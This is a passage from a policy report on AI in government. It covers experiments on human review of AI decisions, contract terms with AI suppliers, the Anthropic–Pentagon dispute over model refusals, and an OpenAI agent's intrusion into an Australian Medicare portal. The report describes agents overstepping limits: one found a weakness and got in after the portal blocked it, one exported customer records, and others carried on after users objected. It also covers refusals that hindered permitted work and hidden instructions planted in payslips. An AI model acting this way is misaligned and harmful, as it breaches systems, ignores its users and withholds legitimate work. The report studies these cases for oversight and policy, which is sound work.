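Green also argues that the promise of review makes governments too willing to adopt flawed systems. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. He objects that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it needs to be accurate and fair in the first place. The same objection applies to Robodebt, since a caseworker who checked only the arithmetic would have approved an unlawful debt.

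When something goes wrong, the reviewer can take the blame. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green puts more of the responsibility on the people who chose the system. He wants agencies to justify each high-stakes system in writing, show evidence that the planned form of review works, and win public approval before they use the system.

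Officials also make many mistakes without AI. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, cite an estimate that 44% of refusals of food stamps, the main US food benefit, are incorrect. A mediocre system with a mediocre reviewer might still do better than officials working alone. Green accepts that algorithms can predict more accurately than officials, but he objects that governments assume the reviewer adds protection without testing whether this is true.

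### What the experiments found

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for it in experiments in the Netherlands before chatbots were common. They gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other information, and varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's.

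The researchers did find selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whichever source the prediction came from. Civil servants showed no such pattern in a later study, conducted soon after the childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

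In the experiment described in *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers also judged advice by their own views, following a mock predictive policing system when it agreed with their professional judgement. Explanations of its recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers who do this may correct a faulty system, but if they are prejudiced, advice from a fair system will not correct them.

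In a larger European experiment with contrasting results, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with either fair or biased AI recommendations. The professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. In its summary for the Commission, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The fair system did reduce gender bias, so the AI's quality affected the result more than having a reviewer did.

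These results conflict partly because the studies measure different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from a machine with advice from a human, but someone who trusts both equally can still accept the machine's errors. Officers with a firm opinion may also have more grounds to question the advice than someone who is unsure.

Caseworkers are often unsure because benefit rules are complicated. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people claim benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

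On average, the suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy from 49% to 70%, and even the worst chatbots added 8 points. But wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. On the 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers got 38% right working alone, 73% with a correct suggestion, and only about 18% with a wrong one. On easy questions, which three quarters of the control group answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two thirds, so many people who would have been right on their own gave a wrong answer.

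The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They also ignored some good advice. Even when the chatbot was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

The questions were deliberately difficult, more than a third of the participants failed an attention check, and nobody could look up the rules. The participants also advise claimants rather than decide claims. Government adjudicators know their own programme better, so they would probably reject more of the wrong suggestions.

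Magesh and colleagues had eight adjudicators at Colorado's unemployment insurance agency draft follow-up questions to claimants and employers in 200 old cases, using an AI tool in some weeks and not in others. All eight found the tool useful. It saved them an average of four seconds per draft, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and quality staff who did not know how each draft had been written saw no overall improvement. Managers helped choose the participants, who worked without the pressure of a backlog, so the results are weak evidence of how the tool would perform in a busy office. But they do show that an agency can't judge such a tool by asking staff whether they find it useful.

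Checking an agent's finished work may be harder still. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that passed the automatic checks. The researchers warned everyone that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

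Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though they presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair. Success rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

A visible failure made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they caught 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the pattern is worrying for an office where reviewers see dozens of correct decisions in a row.

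Better interfaces may help, but the evidence is mixed. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), an experiment on reporting illegal online content, participants chose the legal provision that applied. When the AI was wrong, an "evaluative" interface raised the share of correct answers by 28 percentage points compared with conventional explanations. Evaluative designs generally present evidence for and against the options instead of defending one answer. But in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not noticeably improve their accuracy.

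None of these experiments followed caseworkers as they checked an agent's live decisions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes the whole field for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and theory.

### What it costs to review everything

If a benefits agency's AI system made 10,000 decisions a day and each took three minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 500 hours a day. With a working day of seven and a half hours, the agency would need about 67 full-time staff who did nothing else. These numbers are illustrative.

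If 2% of the decisions are wrong, or 200 a day, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 80 wrong decisions still go out every day. That catch rate is higher than the experiments found. At the 39% that Dissanayake and colleagues measured, about 120 wrong decisions would go out each day. If reviewers did only as well as the Los Angeles caseworkers did when shown a wrong suggestion, about 160 would.

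Reviewers also overrule correct decisions. If they wrongly changed 1% of the 9,800 correct ones, they would add 98 errors to the 80 they missed. The agency would then be paying 67 salaries to reduce wrong decisions from 200 a day to 178.

The same arithmetic illustrates Green's worry about false security. If the agency relies on review to justify accepting a cheaper system that gets 10% of decisions wrong, reviewers who catch 60% of the errors still leave 4% of decisions wrong, compared with 2% for the better system without review.

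Improving the system can also make the reviewer's job harder. Each of the 67 staff sees about 150 decisions a day, three of them wrong. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, a reviewer sees an error about once every three days, and each correct decision gives them a reason to check the next one less closely. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

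### Checking a random sample

An agency can instead check a random sample of decisions more carefully. Colorado already does something like this for unemployment claims, where federal and state quality teams review a random selection of decisions every quarter.

If an agency checks n randomly chosen decisions and finds none wrong, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. This is because, if a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that all n are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, the agency needs to check about 3,000 decisions and find no errors. If it finds one error, it needs to check about 4,700 in total.

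Reviewing a sample takes far less staff time than reviewing everything. The agency makes 200,000 decisions in a month of 20 working days. In that time, ten people could spend half an hour on each of 3,000 sampled cases, ten times as long as the reviewers in the earlier example had.

But the calculation assumes that the checkers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 60%, the limit rises from 3/n to 5/n, and the agency needs 5,000 clean cases instead of 3,000. It can measure the catch rate by secretly adding files with known mistakes to the checkers' queue.

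Reviewing a sample also corrects few errors. If 2% of decisions are wrong, the sample will contain about 60 of the month's 4,000 errors, leaving about 3,940 people with wrong decisions. The sample is mainly useful for detecting a high error rate, so the agency should decide beforehand what rate will make it stop the system and reopen old cases.

**Rare errors** can escape the sample entirely. Suppose the system wrongly stops 20 disability payments a month. Each of the 200,000 decisions has a 1.5% chance of selection, so there is a 74% chance that the sample contains none of the 20. A claim that the error rate is below one in 1,000 would be true, but 20 people would still have wrongly lost their income.

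**Clustered errors** are easy to miss in an average error rate. If the system wrongly refuses all 60 claimants a month who are paid in a foreign currency, those errors make up only 0.03% of decisions, and there is a 40% chance that the sample contains none of them. The agency can reduce this problem by sampling each group of claimants separately and, for small groups, checking every case, but it first has to identify the right groups. Clustering also makes a non-random sample less reliable. If a model update causes errors only on Friday afternoons, a sample of 3,000 files from Monday will contain none of them.

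Deliberately hidden errors are the hardest to catch. If a fraudster plants invisible instructions in ten payslips, there is a 14% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. A checker who opens that file sees an ordinary payslip and a normal approval. To find the fraud, reviewers have to search for hidden text or compare the payslip with the employer's own records, and they have to check files where fraud is likely instead of choosing them at random.

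### When review works

The most practical way to give reviewers more time per case is to give them fewer cases. If one decision in ten is a refusal or a reduction, the agency in the example has 1,000 of them a day, and the same 67 staff could spend half an hour on each. This approach fits the rule that only officials may refuse, reduce, stop or reclaim a benefit. The agency could then review a sample of the approvals, where a mistake usually costs the government more than it costs the claimant.

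Reviewers need the original evidence as well as the AI's account of it. Copilot's error was discovered because the social worker knew or could check what the assessment said. A caseworker could read the payslips and write down the claimant's income before seeing the agent's figure. Green reports that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the AI's recommendation can improve their judgement. He is less hopeful about explanations, which in some studies made people trust wrong recommendations more, and about training, which reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

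A person reviewing an agent's work may also need to see the steps it took. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone and must supervise it as it works. A reviewer who sees only a correct-looking change of address can't tell whether the agent opened a stranger's medical file while making it.

A reviewer's authority to refuse has to be built into the software as well as the job description, so that a refusal blocks the action. Australia's assessors of home support could see a wrong result but had no power to change it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of agent failures, describes a financial firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records after a request worded as routine administration. The export required no approval and was logged only after the data had left. In 25 of 42 lower-autonomy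 incidents where intervention failed, the agent carried on after the user had objected.

The experiments did not test what happens when overriding an algorithm carries a penalty, but a penalty would give staff a reason to agree with it. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, while agreement needs neither. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, still overrode many of their screening tool's errors under such a rule. In a busier office, the extra paperwork could easily deter overrides. Asking for one sentence of reasons for either decision would remove the difference.

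Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described a "liability mismatch" in services for children with special needs, where the people formally responsible for overseeing AI may lack the authority or ability to act. A caseworker in that position has good reason to simply approve the AI's decisions. To change that, managers would have to stop counting the delay against her targets when she rejects a decision, and the agency would have to take responsibility for errors that a reasonable check could not have found.

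## What can a government require of an AI company by contract?

A public body can train its reviewers and restrict its own software, but the AI company still controls the model. A contract is a government's most direct way to influence what the company does with the model. However, the company has to agree to the contract and may have conditions of its own. In 2026, a disagreement over two such conditions led to a court case between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense.

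### The American and European texts

The White House budget office, OMB, published its rules on high-impact uses of AI, M-25-21, alongside its purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). In December 2025 it added M-26-04, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which requires the language models that agencies buy to be reliable and free of ideological bias. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

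These memoranda bind agencies, so a company has no duties under them until an agency writes one into its contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, has proposed a standard clause. The first version, from March 2026, would have overridden the seller's terms of service, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains. GSA postponed that version and in June proposed a narrower one, limited to language models that process government data. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the clause was still a proposal on 20 July.

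A public body can attach the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) to its main contract. The Commission calls the clauses a working document, not an official position. A light version covers other uses, and both versions date from March 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*.

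The high-risk clauses follow the EU's AI Act, whose high-risk duties now start only in December 2027. A benefits office that signs them today can therefore hold its supplier to similar duties a year before the law requires them. But the clauses also copy the Act's gaps. Sanchez-Graells, in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, called the 2023 version a "conveyor belt" for the Act's shortcomings. For example, a tax authority buying software to select returns for audit would probably get the light version of the clauses, because the high-risk list omits that use.

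### Data, updates and tests

Suppose the benefits office in the rent example buys an agent to read claims. The claimants' payslips and medical letters would make valuable training material, and a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. Vought's memo M-25-22 directs agencies to forbid companies from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. This clause deprives companies of useful data, because cases that officials have corrected show where a model fails. Companies may also want to keep prompts temporarily to detect misuse. The office should define its data to include the agent's answers and the caseworkers' corrections, and set a date by which the company must delete any copies kept for security.

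A clause on model changes prevents the silent updates that Britain's reference model forbids. A company that serves every customer the same version will object that keeping an old one running takes up expensive hardware, and that it can't wait weeks to fix a security hole. The contract could allow urgent fixes with same-day notice and require the company to keep the old version available for 90 days after any other change. It should also count changes to filters and the company's standing instructions to the model as model changes, since either can alter an answer while the model stays the same.

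Some customers already get much more than notice. Anthropic could not alter or shut down the Claude models running on Pentagon systems, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it.

Without test results, an office has to rely on the company's marketing. Companies hesitate to share full results because these could show attackers and competitors a model's weaknesses. M-26-04 still leaves much of the evaluation to the companies, and Hickok (2026) criticises it for this and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Even honestly reported results may not show whether the agent can read a handwritten tenancy agreement, so the office should also run its own test on a few hundred old claims. The ban on training has to cover those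 claims too, because otherwise the next model may have learned the answers.

### Logs, audits and incidents

If only the company holds the records, a claimant's appeal may depend on evidence from the party that made the mistake. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems* describes the EU's light clauses, which encourage suppliers to provide logging and keep records. Suppliers object most to handing over a model's internal reasoning, which could help a competitor copy the model. The office doesn't need that reasoning for most disputes. It can store on its own machines every document it sends, every answer it receives, the action taken and the model's version number.

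A right to audit lets a government check whether a company keeps its other promises. For example, an office can't tell from the outside whether a company trained a model on the office's files. Suppliers worry about trade secrets, the privacy of other customers and the cost of hosting hundreds of separate inspections. GSA's June draft exempts trade secrets from the duty to provide documents, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An independent auditor who inspects once and reports to all the public customers would answer most of these objections, provided the company doesn't choose what the auditor sees.

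Incident notification lets a benefits office stop an agent before a fault affects thousands of claims. Companies resist short deadlines because early reports are often wrong and may later be used as evidence against them. A workable clause would require a brief warning within a day or two and a full account later, and the warning would not count as an admission of fault. The clause should also cover faults at other customers, because the benefits office needs to know if the same agent has been leaking files at a bank. But a contract protects only the buyer, and the operator of Australia's Medicare portal had never bought the agent that broke into it. A government therefore also needs duties that apply without a contract.

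### Liability and exit

The EU model clauses leave liability, usually the hardest term to negotiate, to the main contract. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. After its automated welfare debt scheme, Robodebt, Australia agreed to pay victims hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than a year's fees for most software. An AI company can reasonably object to a higher cap because it cannot see how an office uses a general-purpose model, and because one defect could bring claims from every customer at once.

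A fairer division would make each side liable for what it controls. The company would pay without a low cap if it trained on claimants' files, changed the model without notice or concealed a known fault. The office would be responsible to claimants for its decision to let an agent handle their claims, regardless of what it later recovered from the company. GSA's June draft moved away from this by capping suppliers' liability for the cost of removing a system. It also required the government to give suppliers written notice and a chance to fix a breach before ending the contract for cause.

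An exit clause prevents a company from raising its price once leaving has become too difficult. Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* lists protection against vendor lock-in and contract closeout among the memorandum's subjects. The company will rarely hand over the model, its most valuable asset, but the office can insist on taking its own data, prompts, agent instructions, test cases and logs in formats another system can read. It can also insist on several months of continued service while it switches systems.

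### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's version had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, but its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

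That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a new term allowing "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the term "any lawful use".

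At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

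Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts reached different results.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
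| Feared act | To sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | To sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Exclusion lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. In his memorandum, Michael had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. Lin also found no evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its model, and no authority for banning contractors from doing other business with the company. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

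The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude would fail to act when needed. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to refuse tasks can count as "manipulating" it even without a bad motive. It also found that the refused contract term, not Anthropic's advocacy, had led to the exclusion.

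Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. According to the National Law Review, the majority's reading creates a wider problem because it could cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

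The different wording of the laws explains much of the split, but not the opposite findings on why the government acted. Lin emphasised that Anthropic could neither access a model after delivery nor enforce its terms of use by technical means, while Katsas emphasised the training that comes before delivery. Both points can be true. The Pentagon's tests would probably reveal most unwanted refusals, but a war may present situations that the tests did not cover.

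On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings by its own panels since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

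### Which limits may a supplier set?

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses AI but not a company's chief executive. A company could also use the power to refuse for worse causes than Anthropic's. It might, for instance, forbid a tax authority from using its model to audit technology firms.

Anthropic argues that a supplier knows its product's weaknesses and should not have to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. A limit in a contract may also protect people where the law has not caught up, as Amodei argued about surveillance. But that protection is weak because the customer can switch to a supplier that doesn't impose the limit.

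Limits can also hinder ordinary work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was dissatisfied. A benefits office's AI agent might refuse to summarise a claimant's account of domestic violence, which could delay the cases that most need help.

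It seems reasonable to let a supplier set limits on use if it lists them before the sale, adds none during the contract without the customer's consent, and provides a quick way to fix mistaken refusals. Michael objected that the Pentagon would have to phone Anthropic for an exception during an operation. Such a call would be unworkable in missile defence but tolerable in a benefits office. GSA's March draft would have given agencies a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", but the June version retreated from that.

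The dispute also showed that agencies were badly prepared to leave a supplier. Within days of the president's order, the Treasury, the State Department and the federal personnel office had cut off Claude or ordered staff to stop using it. On 2 March the health department told its staff to find out where they depended on Claude and to identify alternatives. An agency should list its dependencies and alternatives before it signs a contract. The contract's exit period would not have helped, because the government, not the supplier, ended the arrangement suddenly.

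### One-dollar deals and British memoranda

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to US federal agencies for $1 per agency, and Google followed with Gemini for less than half that. The offers were for a limited period, and agencies did not have to buy anything afterwards. Such offers let officials try several models cheaply, so an agency need not rely on a single company.

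The cost of a nominal-price offer comes later. An agency with 20,000 users that moved from a nominal price to $25 a month each would pay $6 million a year. By then its staff would have learned to use one assistant and built their work around it, so switching even to a cheaper rival might cost more than staying. The offers may also discourage smaller suppliers, who can't afford to give their product away. Under a one-dollar offer, a common liability cap, set at the fees paid over the past year, would limit the supplier's liability to one dollar. An agency can accept such an offer safely if it agrees the later price in advance, keeps a second model in use and doesn't use nominal-price tools for high-risk work.

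The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. Each sets out areas of cooperation, such as uses in public services and work with the UK's AI Security Institute. DeepMind also promised British scientists priority access to some of its research tools. None of the memoranda obliges the government to buy a product, and none is legally binding, so the government could not enforce them if a company withdrew.

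A company with early access to ministers and officials could shape what the government later decides it needs. Anthropic signed its memorandum before it began building the new GOV.UK assistant. That sequence does not prove favouritism, but officials could reduce suspicion by publishing the terms of each project and opening the next stage to competitors. The government plans eventually to run the assistant itself. This will protect the government more than the memorandum does if the contract gives it the assistant's instructions, test cases and connections to other systems, and the right to replace Claude.

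### What a small state can do

A country with 30,000 officials is a minor customer for a company with worldwide sales, so threatening to leave may achieve little. It can gain some bargaining power by buying jointly with other countries. Estonia and Finland already develop X-Road together through a joint institute, and a similar body could negotiate a single AI contract and pay for one audit. Such a group could use the EU clauses as a common starting text, even outside the EU.

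A small state can protect itself in many ways without the supplier's consent. It can route all requests through its own gateway, as the UAE plans to do, and record them there. It can keep its prompts, agent instructions and test claims in its own files. Once a year it could run 300 old claims through a rival model and have officials check the results. If they find no serious errors, the rate of such errors is probably below about 1%, by the 3/n rule for sampling. That result is a better basis for switching suppliers than a promise of portability. An open-weight model would be a useful second option, though the state would need somewhere to run it.

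The state also decides which tasks to give the model. If a company refuses to freeze a version or announce changes, officials can still use its assistant to draft letters that they will read anyway. They can wait to use AI on benefit claims until the company or another supplier accepts those terms.

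## What does an AI company owe the public when its own system breaks into a government one?

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a Medicare statistics website run by Services Australia. The agency had never bought that agent, so it had no contract that could require OpenAI to report the intrusion, and no Australian law required a report either. OpenAI told the agency in September. The government has since promised a law requiring such reports but has not yet published a draft.

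### What the agent did

The fullest account of the breach comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released to parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June (still 18 June in California), it moved on to the Medicare portal, where researchers look up totals rather than individual records. After the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a weakness that let it in without an account or password. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles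 said it had chosen to "scale the fence", Information Age reported.

The agent read non-public statistics, a list of files, and parts of the portal's internal programs and settings. It also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or login details, deleted data, or kept a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said nothing suggested the agent had obtained personal details. Both accounts are plausible for a portal built to publish totals, but the government has not released its own forensic findings.

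Nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agent to break in. An officer using Australia's federal risk tool would probably have rated the research task low-risk, because it involved no decisions about people. The danger came from the agent's open internet access and how it responded when a website refused a request.

### Ninety-seven days

The table uses Australian dates.

| Date | Event | Days since the intrusion |
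|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and alerts the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the intrusion | 92 |
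| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

On 21 July, OpenAI reported that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, as Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* recounts. It found the Medicare intrusion only because it then searched the records of billions of earlier test and training runs for similar behaviour. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates that discovery to 11 August.

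OpenAI attributed the month between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A full account takes time, but the company could have first sent a short warning that the portal had a hole in it. The weakness was still there when agency staff checked in September, so anyone else who found it that summer could have used it too.

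OpenAI emailed an address the public uses to report security flaws, and staff checked that inbox once a day. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news summary compiled partly by AI. If so, the company had a more direct way to raise the matter.

The government was slow as well. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and a weekend passed before staff began checking whether the report was true. The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the intrusion nine days after the email arrived. In the messages, staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. Above all, the agency's own monitoring had missed the intrusion for 83 days.

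The public learned of the intrusion after 97 days. OpenAI took 54 days to notice it and 29 to report it, and the government took another 14 to disclose it. A strict reporting deadline could have removed most of the 29 days, but only better monitoring by OpenAI or the agency could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed OpenAI to warn the government of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours, Infobae reports. That 48-hour warning is a useful benchmark because it comes from the same company and the same kind of event.

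### Why no law required a report

Australia's reporting duties mostly fall on the organisation that was breached. Under the Privacy Act, a body that loses control of personal information must notify the regulator and the people affected if serious harm is likely. Operators of critical infrastructure must report cyber incidents that affect their own systems, within 12 hours in the worst cases.

These laws make sense when the intruder is a criminal, who will not report himself. OpenAI, by contrast, had a security team, a record of what its agent had done and no wish to hide indefinitely, and Parliament had not written a duty for that situation. As far as anyone knows, the agent took no personal information, so the Privacy Act's duty did not arise for Services Australia either.

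OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they currently decide for themselves whether to report breaches by their agents, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face intrusion and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Without a reporting duty or outside access to those records, the public has to trust Anthropic's account.

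### Why nobody prosecuted OpenAI

The Australian Federal Police told Kate Chaney, the independent MP behind the bill on automated decisions, that they had not opened an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. They saw "no identified need" for further action at that stage, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The victim was the government, which had set up a taskforce in September partly to decide whether to refer the case to the police.

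A prosecution would also have faced a legal problem. Under Australia's Criminal Code, the offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies to a person who intends to get access and knows it is unauthorised. A human who did what the agent did would probably have met that test, but an AI agent is not a person in law, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI knew about the access until August.

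The Code allows a court to attribute intent to a company, for instance if its management permitted the offence or its culture encouraged it. A prosecutor would have had to show that OpenAI tolerated break-ins by its agents, which is much harder than showing that it supervised them badly. Some reports stated that the agent broke no current law, but ministers have been more careful. Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and Albanese gave no direct answer when a reporter asked him about it in November.

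### Australia's changes of course

The government had proposed binding rules two years earlier, in a September 2024 paper on "mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. Its options ranged from changing existing laws to passing a single new one. In November 2024 a Senate committee backed the strongest option. Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) recommended a dedicated law for the whole economy and asked the government to include general-purpose models in its list of high-risk uses.

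Support for mandatory guardrails then weakened. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing them until the government had checked whether existing laws were sufficient. That month the campaign group Australians for AI Safety published a survey in which 80% of the experts consulted called current measures against unauthorised actions by AI agents inadequate, while 11% called them adequate (*As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, 2025). Because the group wanted stronger regulation, its survey is weak evidence of expert opinion in general. But the group did identify the right danger ten months before the intrusion.

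The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the guardrails and relied mainly on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute, but its safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, promised preparation for AI-related incidents. As late as 10 July 2026, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, said that "every relevant agency and regulator" would handle AI safety (Kate Chaney, *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks*, 2026).

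The government began returning to binding rules five days later, when Albanese promised national standards for AI in a University of Sydney speech, *AI in Australia's interests* (2026). Computer Weekly reported that the government expected to legislate in early 2027. Ministers did not learn of the Medicare portal intrusion until two months after the speech, so it cannot have prompted the change. The intrusion probably does explain why, in November, the government added a regulator that Charlton had seemed to rule out in July.

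The 2024 proposal might not have helped with the portal breach anyway. Its ten guardrails focused on testing, record-keeping and human oversight for AI that companies supply to others, and this agent was never on sale.

### The review's 18 recommendations

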